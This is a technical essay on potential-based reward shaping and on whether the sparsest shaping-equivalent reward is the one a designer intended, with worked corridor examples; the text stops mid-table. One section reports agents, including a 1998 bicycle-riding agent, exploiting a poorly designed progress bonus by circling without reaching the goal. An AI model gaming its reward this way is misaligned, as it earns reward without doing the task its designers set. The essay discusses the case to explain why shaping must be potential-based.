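# Whether the sparsest reward among shaping-equivalent rewards is the one the designer intended

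## Potential shaping and the rewards it makes equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer specifies the task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Quite different reward functions can make the same behaviour best, and potential shaping is the best-known way to produce them. It gives every state of the environment a number, called the state's potential. It then adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state the agent reaches minus the potential of the state it leaves. The potentials can take almost any values, so every reward function has infinitely many equivalents.

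Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a door. A "door reward" gives it 1 only for reaching the door, while a "progress reward" gives it something at every step for getting closer. With suitable numbers, walking straight to the door is the best behaviour under both, so nobody can tell from that behaviour alone which reward the designer intended. Often this does no harm, since either reward can be used to train a robot in that corridor. But the difference matters for working out what the task was, or for predicting what the robot would do in a different building. One way to choose is to take the sparsest reward, the one that is zero in the most places. In the corridor that is the door reward, which also looks like something a designer would write. Whether this rule is sound in general depends on exactly which rewards shaping makes equivalent.

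### The model

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) for reaching state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ, here below 1, by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

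G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …

Three more quantities are needed, here in the form that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give them:

- The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π.
- The Q-function Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')] is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards.
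- The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much better the action is than what the policy does in that state.

An optimal policy maximises the expected return. An environment may have several optimal policies, but its optimal value functions, V* and Q*, and its optimal advantage function, A*, are unique. A* is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others.

In the corridor, let γ be 0.9 and let the robot step forwards or backwards. If it steps backwards at the far end, it stays against the wall. Under the door reward, the optimal values at one, two and three steps from the door are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Stepping back from two steps away has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

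### Shaping and the telescoping sum

A potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Shaping a reward R with Φ produces

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

We can define the corridor's potential as the negative of the number of steps to the door, which gives −3 at the far end, then −2, −1, and 0 at the door. Adding the shaping term to the door reward gives a progress reward.

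| Step | Door reward | Shaping term | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, from 3 steps away to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Forward, from 2 to 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Forward, from 1 to the door | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Back, from 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Back, from 2 to 3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Back against the wall, at 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two columns of rewards have little in common to the eye. To see why they are equivalent, add up the discounted shaping terms along any trajectory of T steps:

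[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s0), so the new return is G' = G − Φ(s0). The start state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

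The rewards in the table confirm this. Walking straight to the door earns 0.81 under the door reward and 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81 under the progress reward. Pushing against the far wall for ever earns nothing under the door reward and 0.3 a step under the progress reward, for a discounted total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. The progress reward therefore raises both returns by 3, which is −Φ at the far end.

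Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value function and the Q-function of every policy, giving V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s). The advantage is the Q-function minus the value function, so it doesn't change. In the corridor, shaping raises the Q-value of stepping back from two steps away to 2.729 and the value of that state to 2.9, and the advantage is still −0.171.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move a body between two points doesn't depend on the path. Shaping with −Φ undoes shaping with Φ, and shaping twice is the same as shaping once with the sum of the two potentials. The rewards that shaping can turn into one another therefore form a closed set, here called a shaping class, and each reward in it is a representative of the class. Jenner and colleagues select the representative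 with the smallest weighted sum of squares, which is always unique. An alternative rule is to select the sparsest representative.

### Why potentials and nothing else

Potential shaping differs from an ordinary bonus for progress because it subtracts Φ(s). Klassen's lecture slides on the original shaping paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent does better by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres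 around its starting point. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much for each retreat as it added for each advance.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term F(s, a, s') to the reward preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and all dynamics if and only if F is potential shaping, meaning that F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. The notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

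A special case illustrates why the shaping formula is necessary. Suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. If adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward, so every course of action from a state s must earn the same total. Call that total −Φ(s). For a step that leads with certainty from s to s', the total from s is F(s, a, s') plus γ times the total from s', so F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s') = −Φ(s). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). A single environment yields the formula only for the steps that can occur in it, so the full theorem needs many possible dynamics.

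The theorem covers only fixed additions to the reward, made by a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics. Doubling a reward also preserves its optimal policies, but the theorem does not cover it because the term it adds depends on the reward. Jenner and colleagues considerably weaken the condition on what the designer knows. A designer may know, for example, that the environment is a grid in which the agent cannot jump between distant squares, and be unsure only of where the walls are. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. For one known reward in one known environment, the theorem no longer applies, and many other changes are harmless.

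Designers use shaping because an agent with a sparse reward may wander for a long time before it receives any signal. In the grid world that Ng and colleagues used, a move succeeds with probability 0.8, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the optimal value function. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values incorporate the potential makes the same updates throughout as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. A dense reward in a program's code is therefore weak evidence about the task, because the designer may have made it dense only to speed up training.

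### Terminal states

The telescoping argument omitted the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), because it vanishes over an infinite trajectory. In many tasks, though, the episode ends, for example when the robot reaches the door. The term then remains, and it depends on the agent's final state, which depends on the policy.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two goals. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1000, and another leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. After shaping, the reward is 1000γ for reaching the first goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. For any γ above 10/99, roughly 0.1, the agent now prefers the first goal, which had no reward before shaping.

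Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed making the shaping reward zero on the final step, but this fails because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier, between the states that precede the two goals. The potential must also be zero in the state where a time limit ends an episode, because that state counts as terminal for that episode even if the agent passes through it in another.

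The same condition follows from treating a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and where every further reward is zero. Shaping would add (γ − 1)Φ(s) to each step spent there, and these additions would exactly cancel the surviving term if the process continued forever. When the episode ends instead, the additions are missing, so the term remains unless the terminal state's potential is 0. The corridor's potential therefore falls to 0 at the door. A potential that rose from 0 at the far wall to 3 at the door would violate the condition.

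### What behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour learns which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. In the corridor, a reward of zero for every forward step and a penalty of any size for every backward step makes the walk to the door uniquely optimal. All but one choice of those penalties lies outside the shaping class of the door reward, so optimal behaviour alone does not identify the reward even up to shaping.

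An expert who sometimes errs gives away more, if the errors follow a known pattern. The usual model is an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus at each step is a coefficient λ times the entropy of the policy in that state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, and takes worse actions less often:

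π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ],

where Q and V now include the entropy bonus. The frequency of each mistake reveals its cost.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), ask what an observer could infer who knew this policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and λ. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s')] − v(s), where r is the reward and v the expert's value function. Solving for the reward gives

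r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The function v is the only part of the right side that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state, and that for each choice there is exactly one reward that yields the observed policy and has v as its value function. For instance, choosing v = 0 gives a reward that depends only on how likely the expert was to take each action.

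Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain. In the corridor, the robot can act in three states and has two actions in each, so the reward has six entries. The policy supplies three numbers, which leaves three degrees of freedom, one for each of those states. The door adds none because it is terminal and has value zero.

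Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by v1(s) − v2(s) − γE[v1(s') − v2(s')], which is a shaping term with potential v2 − v1. The data therefore determine the reward only up to shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people choose between options over time. Those models are mathematically the same as the entropy-regularised one.

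*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to general, possibly continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The potentials may change from step to step and must be zero after the last one, the same terminal condition as before. Two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by such a shaping term. If the observer sees only trajectories, the rewards can also differ on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

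These results describe a best case, with unlimited data and an expert who behaves as the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations rarely fit such a model perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot rule out any rewards in the shaping class, but observing the expert under another discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics can.

### Rewards on outcomes and rewards on decisions

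The identifiability results above concern rewards of the form r(s, a), which depend on the state and the action. The door reward has the form R(s, a, s'), which depends also on where the agent ends up. Averaging over the possible next states turns the longer form into the shorter:

r(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s')], with s' drawn from P(s' | s, a).

Potential shaping still applies when the reward is averaged over next states, and adds γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to that average. Cao and colleagues remark that, for a fixed MDP, letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality. This is true for behaviour, because the Q-function depends on the reward only through its average. But averaging discards information that shaping would have kept, so the remark doesn't hold when the question is which reward the designer wrote.

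Suppose the corridor floor is slippery next to the door, so that a forward step reaches the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The door reward gives 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, which averages 0.8. A reward that gives 0.8 for the attempt, whether or not the robot arrives, has the same average, as does one that gives 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping. All three produce the same Q-values and the same behaviour, but no potential turns any of them into another.

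Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind S'-redistribution, which they define as any change to R(s, a, s') that keeps its average over next states the same for each state and action. They prove that, for rewards in the longer form, an entropy-regularised expert's policy is not enough to tell apart rewards that differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution or both. S'-redistribution also allows any reward on a transition that cannot occur under the given dynamics, such as a jump from the far wall to the door, because that transition has no weight in the average.

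Unlike the longer form, the averaged reward depends on the dynamics. If the floor became more slippery and the step succeeded only half the time, the door reward would still be 1 for arriving, but its average would fall to 0.5. When the dynamics are deterministic, each action has only one feasible outcome, so the two forms agree on every feasible transition.

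## What it means for a reward to be the sparsest

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, treat the choice of a representative as an optimisation problem. They start from any reward R in the shaping class and a cost J, which gives every reward function a number. They then search for the potential whose shaped reward has the lowest cost:

minimise J(R_Φ) over all potentials Φ, where R_Φ is R shaped with Φ.

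Jenner and Gleave wanted to make learned rewards easier for people to check, and a sparse reward is easy to check because only a few transitions need attention. The same formula can be used to try to recover the designer's reward. For either purpose, "sparsest" has no meaning until J is defined, which requires deciding what to count, which transitions to include and how much the size of a nonzero reward matters.

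Each of these decisions can change which reward is sparsest, even in the three-step corridor with γ = 0.9. The main alternative to the door reward is an advantage-like reward, which comes from shaping the door reward with the optimal values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 as the potential. It gives 0 for every forward step, and −0.19, −0.171 and −0.081 for stepping back from one, two and three steps from the door.

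### Transitions, actions or states

A reward R(s, a, s') has one entry for each transition, and the averaged form r(s, a) has one for each state-action pair. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the states where at least one action has a nonzero reward.

Counting nonzero rewards by transition and by state-action pair can give different counts when an action's outcome is random. On the slippery floor next to the door, a forward step succeeds with probability 0.8. The optimal value one step from the door satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. Shaping with the optimal values changes the reward for arriving from 1 to 1 − 0.976 = 0.024, and the reward for slipping from 0 to 0.9 × 0.976 − 0.976 = −0.098. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero. The forward step therefore has two nonzero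 transitions but no nonzero state-action pair under the advantage-like reward, compared with one nonzero transition and one nonzero state-action pair under the door reward.

Which of two rewards is sparser can also depend on whether we count state-action pairs or states. For example, a lobby has three doors to the street, and the agent's only actions there are to leave by one of them. Two rooms lead into the lobby, by one action each. A reward of 1 for reaching the street is nonzero on three state-action pairs, all in one state. Giving the lobby a potential of 1 cancels those three rewards and creates a reward of 0.9 for entering the lobby from either room. The new reward is sparser by pairs, since it is nonzero on only two, but it is less sparse by states because those pairs lie in two different states.

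The best unit to count depends on where the reward came from. An observer who relies on behaviour can infer at most the averaged reward, so they have no basis for counting anything finer than state-action pairs. Someone who has the reward function itself, as program code or a trained network, can count transitions. Advantage-like rewards look least sparse when we count states, because a state counts if even one of its actions is penalised. This is why Devidze and colleagues call the reward shaped with optimal values dense, although it is zero on at least one action in every state.

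### Which transitions to include

The corridor has three states in which the robot can act, two actions in each, and four places where a step could conceivably end, counting the door. That makes 24 conceivable transitions, of which only six are feasible. The other 18 include jumps from the far wall to the door, which a rule that gives 1 for reaching the door also rewards. A sample may contain fewer than six transitions. For example, data from an expert who always walks straight to the door contain only the three forward steps.

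| Transitions included | Nonzero under the door reward | Nonzero under the advantage-like reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 conceivable transitions | 6 | 18 |
| The 6 feasible transitions | 1 | 3 |
| The 3 steps of the expert's walk | 1 | 0 |

The door reward is sparser on the first two sets, but the advantage-like reward is zero everywhere on the expert's data. This happens with any data that consist of a single path without loops, because each state's potential can be set to cancel the reward on the step that leaves that state. The sparsest reward on such data is therefore uninformative.

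Researchers who measure distances between rewards face a similar decision. They usually convert each reward to a standard representative of its class before comparing them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) contrasts EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2020), which ignores the dynamics, with DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022), which takes them into account. Jenner and colleagues object that EPIC evaluates rewards even on transitions known to be impossible, which can make two rewards look unreasonably far apart. They define rewards only on transitions that the environment allows.

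Including every conceivable transition makes sense if the reward must also work in other environments, where transitions that are impossible in this one may be possible. But it requires knowing the reward on those transitions, which an observer can't learn from behaviour in this environment alone. An observer who infers the reward from that behaviour can therefore use at most the feasible transitions.

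Large environments may require sampling transitions. Jenner and Gleave gave equal weight to all possible transitions in small grid worlds. Their other test environment, mountain car, is a standard control task with infinitely many transitions, so they sampled transitions from the distribution they also used for their plots. Equal weighting is also ambiguous in a continuous environment because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, it depends on the coordinates that describe the states and actions.

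### Counting rewards or adding up their sizes

The most literal measure of sparsity is the L0 count, the number of nonzero entries. Jenner and Gleave do not use it because it is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and because learned rewards contain noise, so they are usually not exactly equivalent to any sparse reward. They instead use an L1 measure, which averages the absolute reward |r|, and a measure that averages log(1 + |r|). The logarithm penalises one large reward less than several small ones with the same total, which brings this measure closer to a count.

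The next table compares the two corridor rewards and the progress reward on the six feasible transitions. It uses sums instead of averages, which does not affect the ranking.

| Reward | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute rewards | Sum of log(1 + absolute reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Advantage-like | 3 | 0.442 | 0.41 |
| Progress | 6 | 6.1 | 4.01 |

The door reward has the lowest count, but the advantage-like reward scores lowest on both substitute measures, because its three penalties are so small that together they add less to either measure than a single reward of 1 would.

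The ranking under the logarithmic measure also depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward at the door is 10 instead of 1, the penalties in the advantage-like reward grow tenfold too. The logarithmic measure is then 2.40 for the door reward and 2.65 for the advantage-like reward, so the ranking reverses, even though rescaling does not change the task. The reversal happens when the reward at the door is about 7. The L0 and L1 measures rank rewards the same way at every scale.

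The great advantage of the L1 cost is that it turns the search for a potential into a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Absolute values are not linear, but there is a standard way around this. For each transition i, from s_i to s'_i with reward r_i, add an unknown t_i and require

−t_i ≤ r_i + γΦ(s'_i) − Φ(s_i) ≤ t_i.

The problem is then to minimise the sum of the t_i. The constraints keep each t_i at or above the absolute shaped reward, and minimising the sum makes the two equal. The discount factor and the original rewards are known, so the objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns Φ and t. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently and find a global minimum.

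For the corridor, the programme has three potentials, six bounds and twelve inequalities. Its only solution is Φ = 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at one, two and three steps from the door, which gives the advantage-like reward. So in this case the L1 objective does not approximate the L0 answer, because it selects a different reward that gives nothing for reaching the door.

Jenner and Gleave used gradient descent, which also works when a neural network represents the potential. With the logarithmic cost, gradient descent may stop at a potential that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

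### The zeros that shaping always provides

Some zeros say nothing about the reward, because shaping can produce them for any reward at all. Consider an environment with n states and m actions in each, and count state-action pairs, so that the reward has n × m entries. Choose one action π(s) in each state. The shaped reward is zero on all the chosen actions if

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] = r(s, π(s)) for every state s.

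These are n linear equations in n unknowns, the potential's values in the n states. They have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. If two potentials solved them, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s')] in every state. The largest absolute value of D would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if D is zero everywhere. The one solution is the value function of the policy π.

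Shaping can therefore always make n entries zero, so the sparsest representative has at most n(m − 1) nonzero entries. Whatever the task, at least half of the entries can be made zero when each state has two actions, and at least a tenth when each state has ten.

Shaping can make at most n entries zero in a reward with no special structure. Making n + 1 entries zero would require n potentials to satisfy n + 1 equations. That is possible only if the rewards on those entries satisfy a particular linear relation, which has probability zero when rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

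Such a reward also has many sparsest representatives. With 5 states and 2 actions, each representative has 10 entries, and the sparsest have 5 nonzero entries. Shaping can make the reward for one chosen action in each state zero, and each of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose these actions gives a different sparsest representative. Shaping may also be able to cancel both rewards in one state and neither in another, so 32 is a lower limit. The upper limit is 252, the number of ways to choose 5 entries out of 10.

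There are 20 ways to choose three of the corridor's six steps, and shaping can cancel the rewards on 18 of these sets, only 8 of which contain one step from each state. It fails on the other two sets because their three equations contain only two potentials. One set consists of the steps that involve only the door and the two states nearest it, and the other consists of the steps that involve only the two states farthest from the door. An unstructured reward in the corridor would therefore have 18 representatives tied at three nonzero entries.

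Shaping can make any reward in the corridor zero on at least three entries. The door reward is zero on five, and only the two extra zeros are evidence of structure in the reward. The advantage-like reward is zero on exactly three.

The guarantee depends on what we count. If we count states, as Devidze and colleagues do, a state is zero only when the rewards for all m of its actions are zero, which requires satisfying m equations. For an unstructured reward, shaping can therefore zero at most n/m states, or two of the five in the example. If we count all conceivable transitions, the reward has n × m × n entries but there are still only n potentials to adjust, so shaping can zero a far smaller share of an unstructured reward.

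### A unique representative that is not sparse

Minimising the sum of squares, also called the squared L2 norm, avoids ties, and Jenner and colleagues characterise the unique minimum by a balance condition. With equal weights, setting the derivative of the sum with respect to Φ(s) to zero gives

sum of rewards on transitions out of s = γ × sum of rewards on transitions into s.

Jenner and colleagues call a reward divergence-free if it satisfies this condition in every state. The term comes from physics, where a flow without sources or sinks has zero divergence.

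In the corridor, with the door's potential fixed at 0, this reward gives −0.083, −0.075 and 0.047 for the forward steps from three, two and one steps away, and −0.092, −0.102 and −0.114 for the backward steps from the same states. The balance condition holds one step from the door, for example, because the two rewards for leaving that state add up to −0.067, which is 0.9 times the reward of −0.075 for entering it. The sum of squares is 0.047, against 0.072 for the advantage-like reward and 1 for the door reward, but none of the six rewards is zero. Squaring penalizes one large reward more than several small ones with the same total, so the minimum spreads reward over many transitions.

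Minimizing the L0 count gives sparse representatives, but often many of them, while minimizing the sum of squares gives a single representative that is usually dense. Not every norm gives a unique representative. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers the larger class that also allows S'-redistribution, where the smallest representative is unique for any weighted L2 norm but not for the L∞ norm, the largest absolute reward anywhere. A representative used to measure the distance between two rewards should be unique but does not need to be sparse.

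The sum of squares is also much less sensitive to noise than the L0 count. Jenner and colleagues show that the divergence-free representatives of two rewards are no farther apart in L2 distance than the rewards themselves. But if a tiny random error is added to each of the door reward's six entries, shaping can almost certainly make no more than three of them zero. The minimum count rises from 1 to 3, and 18 representatives share it. The noisy door reward is not among them, because all six of its entries are nonzero. Ignoring rewards below some threshold would restore the door reward, but this requires choosing the threshold.

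### How hard it is to find the sparsest reward

With deterministic moves and no discounting, shaping cancels the reward r on a step from s to s' exactly when

Φ(s) − Φ(s') = r.

Finding the sparsest representative means choosing the potentials so that as many of these equations as possible hold at once. Any list of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns can be turned into such a problem by making each unknown a state and each equation an action that leads from one state to another.

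O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou showed in *Hardness of Max-2Lin and Max-3Lin over integers, reals, and large cyclic groups* (2011) that this problem is hard even to approximate. When some potential would cancel the rewards on 99% of the transitions, it is still hard to find one that cancels them on even 1%, and the same is true for any pair of percentages strictly between 0 and 100. Allowing potentials to be any real numbers, not just integers, doesn't make the problem easier.

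In 2011 this result depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each unknown takes a label from a finite set, and each constraint links two unknowns so that the label of one determines the label of the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard problems have no efficient general algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

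OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) notes that it comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, the proof efficiently converts 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into unique games. The problem O'Donnell and colleagues studied is therefore NP-hard to approximate, and this result no longer depends on an unproved conjecture.

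Discounting does not make the problem easy. In some tasks, the agent moves from one of several first rooms to one of several second rooms and then leaves. Cancelling the reward r on the first move requires Φ(s) − γΦ(s') = r, where s is the first room and s' is the second. If γΦ(s') is treated as the unknown for the second room, this becomes an undiscounted equation. Any system of undiscounted equations can be written this way by giving each unknown one copy among the first rooms and another among the second, which weakens the hardness result by only a constant factor. The final moves add one equation for each second room, which makes little difference when there are many first moves.

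These results concern the worst case, and the problem is easier when the sparsest reward has very few nonzero entries. *Almost Consistent Systems of Linear Equations* (Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for equations with at most two unknowns each and any rational coefficients, so it also covers rational discount factors below 1. Its running time grows roughly like 2 to the power k log k, times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where k is the number of equations that must fail, which here is the number of nonzero rewards. This is manageable for a building with thousands of rooms and one rewarded door, but not for an unstructured reward, for which k is n(m − 1).

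This also depends on whether nonzero rewards are counted per transition or per state-action pair. If moves are random, the equation for a single transition still involves two potentials, but the equation for a state-action pair involves the potential of every possible next state. Dabrowski and colleagues prove that with three or more unknowns per equation, the general problem has no algorithm of this kind under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The L1 programme remains easy to solve in all these cases, but its solution may not be the sparsest reward, as in the corridor.

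## Rewards made by subtracting a value function

In the corridor, minimizing L0 selects the door reward, while minimizing L1 selects the advantage-like reward. Every shaping class contains an advantage-like reward, whatever the designer wanted, because the task's optimal value function can always serve as the potential. From a rule that usually selected this reward, we could learn which actions are best and by how much, but not which reward the designer wrote.

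### The optimal value function as the potential

Shaping a reward R with V* and averaging over the next states gives

E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

The new expected reward is the optimal advantage, so it is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Shaping also subtracts the potential, here V*, from the optimal value function, so the new optimal value is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0 in every state, and the best an agent can do is avoid penalties.

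Ng and colleagues recommended V* as a potential in their original paper because the agent would then only have to learn the nonzero Q-values. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), Zou, Ren and colleagues argue that the main benefit is in credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions led to a later success or failure. After shaping with V*, a mistake has a negative expected reward as soon as the agent makes it. When outcomes are random, individual rewards can still be positive, such as the 0.024 for reaching the door across the slippery floor.

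Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove a converse in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If the highest expected reward in every state is zero, the optimal value is also zero in every state. No expected reward is positive, so no policy can earn more than zero, and a policy that always takes a zero-reward action earns zero. Shaping with Φ changes the optimal value to V* − Φ, which is zero everywhere only if Φ = V*, so each shaping class contains only one expected reward of this kind.

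Knox and colleagues also point out that the discount factor no longer affects which actions are optimal, because there is no future value to discount. With γ = 0, the door reward gives a robot two steps from the door no reason to walk forwards, but the advantage-like reward still penalises stepping back.

Researchers have also proposed potentials other than V* for training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note that the shaping theorem doesn't specify which potential to use, and that V* is known only once the task has been solved. They instead use the agent's current estimate of V*, multiplied by a constant η. If learning converges, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times V*. They prove convergence only for small η, though they tried values up to 10 on Atari games. In the corridor, a potential equal to any fraction of V* strictly between 0 and 1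 leaves a reduced reward at the door and three reduced penalties. These four nonzero rewards make it less sparse than either the door reward or the full advantage-like reward.

*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) looks for the potential that minimises a bound on how far ahead an agent has to plan. The solution is halfway between V* and the highest Q-value of a policy that acts at random. In the corridor, this potential is 1, 0.78 and 0.64 at one, two and three steps from the door, and the shaped reward is nonzero on five of the six steps. A potential that speeds up learning can therefore make the reward much less sparse.

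### Every policy has its own representative

The derivation also works for any other policy π. Shaping with V^π turns the expected reward into A^π, and the value of π becomes zero in every state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses shaped rewards of this kind, with an estimated value function as the potential, to train simulated robots to run and stand up.

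Value functions other than V* also give a unique representative. Skalse and colleagues prove in *STARC* that, for any fixed policy, subtracting its value function and averaging over next states maps all rewards that differ by shaping or S'-redistribution to the same reward. Someone who wants a standard form for comparing rewards can therefore use whichever policy is easiest to evaluate.

If π is deterministic, A^π contains the n zeros that shaping can always produce. When π randomises between actions of unequal value, the rewards in each state are only guaranteed to average to zero, weighted by π's action probabilities.

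The corridor has eight deterministic policies, but some share a value function, so they supply only four different representatives.

| Policy | Values at 1, 2 and 3 steps | Nonzero rewards | Sum of absolute rewards | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward (optimal) | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 3 | 0.442 | 0 |
| Forward, except back at 3 steps | 1, 0.9, 0 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Forward at 1 step, back at 2 steps | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
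| Back at 1 step | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the door reward. A robot that steps back whenever it is next to the door never reaches the door, so its value function is zero everywhere, and subtracting that function leaves the reward unchanged. The door reward is therefore also the advantage function of this policy, which fails at the task.

Only the optimal policy's representative has no positive entry, so the signs of the entries identify the optimal policy. The number of zeros does not, because the optimal policy ties for the fewest here. The sign test holds in general. If A^π is never positive, no policy can have a return above zero under it, and π's own return is exactly zero, so π must be optimal.

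### One state with nothing leading into it

A one-state example shows when the sparsest reward is the optimal advantage. The state has four actions, each of which ends the episode, and no transition leads into it. The terminal potential is zero, so shaping subtracts the same number, the state's potential Φ, from all four payoffs.

With payoffs of (0, 0, 0, 10), subtracting 0 is the sparsest choice and keeps the designer's single reward of 10. The advantage function subtracts 10, which gives (−10, −10, −10, 0), with three nonzero entries.

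With payoffs of (0, 10, 10, 10), subtracting 10 gives the sparsest reward, (−10, 0, 0, 0). This is exactly the advantage function, and it consists of a single penalty for the one bad action. A designer could have written this penalty for an exit that sets off an alarm, or could have written a reward of 10 for each of the three acceptable exits. Both rewards belong to the same shaping class, so choosing the sparsest one recovers the designer's reward only in the first case.

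In a state like this, each way of choosing a representative corresponds to a familiar statistic:

- The L0 count subtracts the most common payoff, since every payoff equal to Φ becomes zero.
- The L1 cost subtracts the median. Raising Φ slightly adds to the cost of every payoff below it and reduces the cost of every payoff above it, so the cost is lowest when the two sides balance.
- The L2 cost subtracts the mean. This is the balance condition of Jenner and colleagues with no incoming transitions, which requires the outgoing rewards to add up to zero.
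- The optimal advantage subtracts the maximum.

All four can differ, as they do for five actions with payoffs of 0, 0, 2, 3 and 10.

| Rule | Amount subtracted | Resulting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 0 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 10 |
| L1 cost | 2 | −2, −2, 0, 1, 8 |
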